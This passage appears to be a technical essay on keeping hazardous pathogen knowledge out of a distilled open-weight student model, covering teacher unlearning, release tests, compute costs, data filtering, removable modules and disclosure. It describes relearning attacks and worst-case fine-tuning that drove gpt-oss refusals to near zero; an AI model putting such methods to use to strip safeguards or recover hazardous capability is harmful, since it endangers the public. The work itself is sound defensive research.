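A developer that distils its own model chooses the teacher, the training text and the student's starting weights, so it can check every route by which a removed capability might reach the student. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers who already plan to distil a model unlearn the teacher first, and they expect this step to add very little overhead. Their experiments end with a student that relearns the removed capability slowly, but a product also has to go through post-training, and someone has to decide in advance which test results would hold back its release.

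Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a 2B student distilled from a 27B teacher on 2 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for the smallest Gemma 2 model. The company doesn't want the student to know how to make pathogens more dangerous.

### The steps and what should stop them

| Step | Failure it guards against | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the capability | A target that is too vague to test or that customers need | No test separates it from permitted work |
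| 2. Build forget and retain sets | Unlearning a style of writing instead of a subject | A classifier can tell the sets apart by style alone |
| 3. Unlearn the teacher | Damage to neighbouring subjects | Scores in those subjects fall below an agreed minimum |
| 4. Test the teacher | Traces that the student could learn | Hazardous answers still have raised probabilities |
| 5. Generate new teacher outputs | Old labels from the original teacher | Any batch of labels has an uncertain origin |
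| 6. Distil | A student that starts with the capability or ends up too weak | The starting weights are not new random ones, or general scores miss their target |
| 7. Attack the student by fine-tuning | A latent capability | The student relearns clearly faster than a model trained on filtered text |
| 8. Post-train | New data that teaches the capability again | Hazardous scores rise more than in the filtered model after the same training |
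| 9. Attack again | Knowledge that post-training made easier to recover | The student fails step 7's test, or becomes more dangerous than models already available |

A failure in the first four steps wastes little work because the developer can correct the data or try another unlearning method, but a failure after step 6 can waste a whole distillation run.

For the reasons given in the previous section, unlearning is more practical for facts about particular pathogens than for the ability to find weaknesses in software.

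The forget and retain sets should differ in subject and as little else as possible. One way to check is to delete the technical terms from both and train a small classifier to tell them apart. If it still can, the unlearning method could rely on the same differences. The retain set should also include plenty of material from neighbouring subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed hazardous biology from three large open-weight models. Ten biology and health subjects supply 15 per cent of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the resulting fall in the score. An average over all subjects would understate this damage.

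In step 4, multiple-choice tests can overstate what the teacher knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so a model without the knowledge could score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They discarded the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, they hid the list of options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. This version suits an unlearned teacher better, because the student will train on the teacher's probabilities.

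Step 5 is mostly record-keeping, but mistakes can be large at this scale. If 1 per cent of the labels came from the original teacher, the student would train on 20 billion of them.

O'Brien and colleagues provide a demanding standard for step 7. They fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. Lee and colleagues' attack on their own language models used about 8 million tokens and 500 steps. Nobody has shown that a student distilled from an unlearned teacher would resist the longer attack.

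A filtered model of the same size can serve as the benchmark, as the oracle did in the small experiments. Suppose it needs 200 million tokens to reach the original teacher's score. A student that needs 180 million has little or no advantage from hidden knowledge, while one that needs 20 million clearly has some. The developer should choose the acceptable ratio between the student's token count and the filtered model's before seeing the result.

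Post-training can unintentionally undo unlearning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with life-science material removed from the data. RMU had lowered the WMDP biology score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent, and this training raised it to 78.3. On a Gemma 4 model, gradient difference had lowered the score to 28.6 per cent, the lowest of any method that did not ruin the model's general abilities, but the same training raised it to 77.4. A developer who tested only before post-training would have picked that method and released a model with nearly all its hazardous knowledge.

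These models had kept their old weights, so a fresh student should do better. But a student's post-training data often includes answers from other assistant models, which may never have gone through unlearning. The second attack therefore has to test for any capabilities those answers added.

### What the extra step costs

By the rule of thumb used earlier (six operations per parameter per token for training and two for running a model), the student's own training needs

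6 · (2 × 10⁹) · (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²² operations,

and the teacher's predictions need

2 · (27 × 10⁹) · (2 × 10¹²) = 1.08 × 10²³.

The whole run comes to about 1.3 × 10²³. If the forget and retain sets together amount to 0.01 per cent of the tokens, or 200 million, unlearning the teacher takes

6 · (27 × 10⁹) · (2 × 10⁸) = 3.2 × 10¹⁹,

which is 0.025 per cent of the run. By this count, unlearning is almost free, but some of the other costs are much larger:

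| Item | Operations | Share of the distillation run |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the teacher once | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.025% |
| Trying three methods at eight settings each | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.6% |
| Replacing stored teacher outputs | 1.1 × 10²³ | 82% |
| Distilling a second, unrestricted student | 1.3 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Training a filtered 2B model for comparison | 2.4 × 10²² | 18% |
| One relearning attack with 300 million tokens | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.003% |

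Only a developer who has stored the teacher's outputs needs to replace them after unlearning. Storing these labels makes sense when several students learn from one teacher. With 256 tokens per position, as in Gemma 3, and four bytes for each token, the labels for 2 trillion positions would take up about 2 petabytes. After unlearning, the developer can't use the old labels for the restricted student, but can reuse the new ones for every later restricted student.

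A company that also wants to sell an unrestricted version needs a second student. If it still has the original teacher's labels, it only has to train the student, which takes 18 per cent of the compute of a full run. It could instead fine-tune the restricted student on the hazardous material, which takes far less compute. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that knowledge added after pre-training may be less effective than knowledge acquired during it.

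Shilov and colleagues also measure lost general performance by how much less compute an ordinary training run would need to perform equally well. For their own removal method, the figure was about 5 per cent. If unlearning the teacher hurt the student by the same amount, the loss would be equivalent to 6.6 × 10²¹ operations of training, roughly 200 times as many as the unlearning requires. Nobody has measured this loss for a student of the size in the example.

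Failed runs could add even more. If one student in four failed the attack test in step 7, the developer would need an average of 1.33 runs per release. A pilot could reduce this risk. Training a student and a filtered comparison model on a tenth of the tokens would take about 12 per cent of the full run, and would be worthwhile if it caught most of the bad teachers. UNDO with modest damage could serve the same purpose, but neither kind of pilot has been shown to predict how the full student behaves.

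### Filtering the pre-training data

A developer could avoid unlearning by never teaching the model the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their training-data filter has two stages. First, a program searches for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps the 92 per cent of documents that contain fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then reviews the rest. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the first stage flags.

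The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training, and they did not lose unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. But the original model was fairly weak. The team trained it only until it reached about 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and a stronger model might work out more from the text that remains after filtering.

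The filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. At the same rate per token, filtering 2 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.5 per cent of the distillation run in the example. Trying 24 unlearning settings takes a similar amount, so neither method has a clear advantage in compute.

A classifier trained on a sample can label a whole corpus, which narrows the contrast Lee and colleagues draw between labelling everything and using their small forget set. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on 8.2 million tokens, with labels from other models.

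Filtering single tokens can remove dangerous knowledge that appears in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Once a classifier flags a token, the developer can use either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model reads the token but is not trained to predict it. With removal, the developer also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

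Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8B parameters. When they removed medical tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects.

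They also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text a 1.8B model needed to match the unfiltered one again. Recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found. The two teams used different tests, and medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons, so more of it probably survives in the documents a filter keeps.

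A partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no clear difference in biology performance.

Developers have to filter the data before they pre-train the teacher. If they filter only the distillation text, the original teacher can still pass on the knowledge through its probabilities on harmless passages. Retraining a 27B teacher on 13 trillion tokens takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, 16 times as many as the distillation run. The main advantage of unlearning is therefore that a developer can apply it to an existing teacher.

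### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

Some methods let a model learn the dangerous material but confine it to parts that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to isolate its knowledge of biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then followed different rules for three kinds of text:

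- Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts.
- Some articles labelled as safe ran with the reserved parts switched off, so the rest of the network had to manage without them.
- All other text trained the whole network normally.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Fine-tuning then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one, the same number as for a strictly filtered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million.

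The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A filter that missed the same fifth would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. This tolerance seems to arise because once the reserved parts specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly updates them too. The researchers describe these results as a proof of concept because the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

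This way, one training run produces both a full and a restricted model, without a second run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several restricted subjects. Each layer has a large core and a small extra module for each subject, and the developer switches on only the modules that a given customer may use. A single run approximated five models trained separately on filtered data.

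Both approaches require pre-training from scratch, but Jin and colleagues developed REX for existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. REX adds eight experts to every layer, initially copied from those with the highest use on hazardous text relative to ordinary text. The developer trains only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on ordinary text, then deletes the new experts and cleans up what remains with a light form of RMU.

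On Qwen3.5, REX lowered the WMDP biology score to 32.4 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 42.8 per cent, whereas the same fine-tuning had raised the RMU model's score to 78.3 per cent. The version that kept its extra experts scored 81.7 per cent after fine-tuning. The result was weaker on Intern-S2, where the restricted version's score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 per cent.

These figures apply to the developer's own post-training. Jin and colleagues put the extra experts back during fine-tuning to absorb hazardous updates, then removed them again. Someone who downloads the restricted model does not have those experts. The old weights once held the hazardous knowledge, and RMU may only have hidden what was left, so an attack on the restricted version could go much faster than the post-training results suggest. Distilling the restricted model into a fresh student would remove that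 doubt but would require a full distillation run.

### Which method fits which release

A developer about to train a new teacher should filter the training data if it already knows what to exclude. Filtering takes few extra resources, has been tested on the largest models trained from scratch in this research, and benefits every student distilled from that teacher. Filtering individual tokens suits subjects scattered through ordinary documents. Localisation is worth trying if the labels are unreliable or the developer wants to sell versions with and without the capability, provided it can accept a method tested mainly on small models.

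Unlearning before distillation fits a narrower case, in which the hazard became clear only after the teacher was trained and the developer already plans to distil the teacher into a student trained from scratch. If the student starts from pretrained weights instead, unlearning in the teacher does little by itself, and the developer also has to clean the student's own pre-training data.

The methods also work together. Filtering the distillation text removes the passages most likely to draw hazardous predictions from the teacher, and applying unlearning to the teacher can reduce the hazardous information in its predictions on the rest. For a serious hazard, the small added burden of doing both seems justified.

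### Worst-case fine-tuning as a release test

The final attack can follow the example of Wallace and colleagues, who trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, data on the dangerous subject and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

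The first part of the attack rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. For biology, the team then used reinforcement learning with a web browser. The training data included public question sets, such as WMDP, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another model. Training on WMDP meant it was no longer a fair test, so a developer copying this method would need to hold back some questions for testing.

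The attacked model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that publishing the model would add little to existing risk, which contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

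For a distilled student, the test should also include a student of the original teacher and the filtered comparison model. If the released student ends up as dangerous as the original teacher's student, the unlearning provided no protection against this attacker. If it ends up close to the filtered model, the remaining danger comes from what the student learned from the attack.

Such a test could easily cost more than the distillation. If one processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the example distillation run takes about 92,000 processor-hours and costs about $230,000, less than a quarter of the attacker's $1 million budget. That budget may be unrealistic for an attack on a 2B model, because an attacker with that much money would probably start from a larger open model. A smaller budget would be reasonable as long as the comparison includes the best open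 models an attacker could use instead.

Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added over existing open models, because they did not fine-tune those models in the same way. Over time, however, a purely relative standard can let risk grow. If five developers each release a model 3 points more dangerous than the last, every step looks small, but the total is 15 points. The standard therefore also needs an absolute limit. OpenAI also ran the main tests on its own product, which is a good reason to give outside testers access to the student before release.

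### Search tools and longer reasoning

A model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

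They point out that a person with a search tool can read the same passage without the model, which limits the harm from simple look-ups. This is less reassuring if the model can find twenty papers, compare their methods and plan the work. A student keeps these general skills when it loses facts about pathogens, so the developer should run the tests in steps 7 and 9 with search tools switched on. Adding circuit breaking to a fresh student would make sense for a closed model, where customers cannot change the weights.

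The same weakness can be useful in a closed product. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. One restricted student could then serve all users, so the company would not need to distil an unrestricted version.

Longer reasoning may restore some capabilities without new information, as in the earlier example of multiplying by repeated addition. A model may also be able to derive an attack on a piece of software from its code. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting and found that taking the most common answer from several independent attempts did not improve its results on two biology tests. This is only weak evidence about unlearned students, because gpt-oss had not gone through unlearning and a majority vote cannot recover an answer that few attempts produce.

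Reinforcement learning after distillation can strengthen reasoning of this kind. In OpenAI's study of copied reasoning, this training greatly raised students' scores on offensive security. A developer that updates a released student with more reinforcement learning should therefore treat the update as a new release and repeat the last two steps.

### Reporting what the student lost

Developers with published recipes report filtering rather than unlearning, usually in general terms. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited several leading companies that said they filtered harmful material from their pre-training data, but none described precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

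Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, proposes a standard form of disclosure for distilled models, the Distillation Loss Statement. Wang's main concern is accidental loss. A student may match its teacher's benchmark score and still be worse at judging its own uncertainty, citing evidence or refusing the right requests. The statement therefore asks for:

- the intended use and the main measure of success;
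- other abilities of the teacher that matter for that use;
- the signals used to preserve them and the difficult cases used to test them;
- losses that the developer found, and relevant ones it did not measure;
- losses it accepts or intended, with reasons;
- what users should conclude.

The developer would list unlearning as an intended loss. In the example, it might write that it had removed knowledge of pathogen enhancement from the teacher, that biology scores had fallen by 3 points as a side effect, and that it had not tested attacks longer than 300 million tokens. Wang's template has no separate entries for the student's starting weights or the results of relearning attacks, both of which a security reader would need. It also sets no numerical limits, because the same loss can be harmless in one product and serious in another.

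The statement is only a proposal, and it relies on developers to report honestly. Its most useful part may be the requirement to list what nobody measured, since readers can otherwise mistake a low score on ordinary questions for proof that a capability was removed.

Safety frameworks can cover distilled models without mentioning distillation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, classes a model as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Because this definition depends on what a model can do, it also applies to distilled models.

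A rule based on training compute would be harder to apply, because the total depends on which computation counts. In the example, the student's own training takes 2.4 × 10²² operations, the distillation run takes 1.3 × 10²³, and adding the teacher's pre-training brings the total to 2.2 × 10²⁴, more than 90 times the first figure. Counting only the student's own training would understate its abilities, since it learns more per token from soft labels. A rule based on capability avoids this problem, but for an open-weight student it needs to cover the model after an attack as well as the published version.
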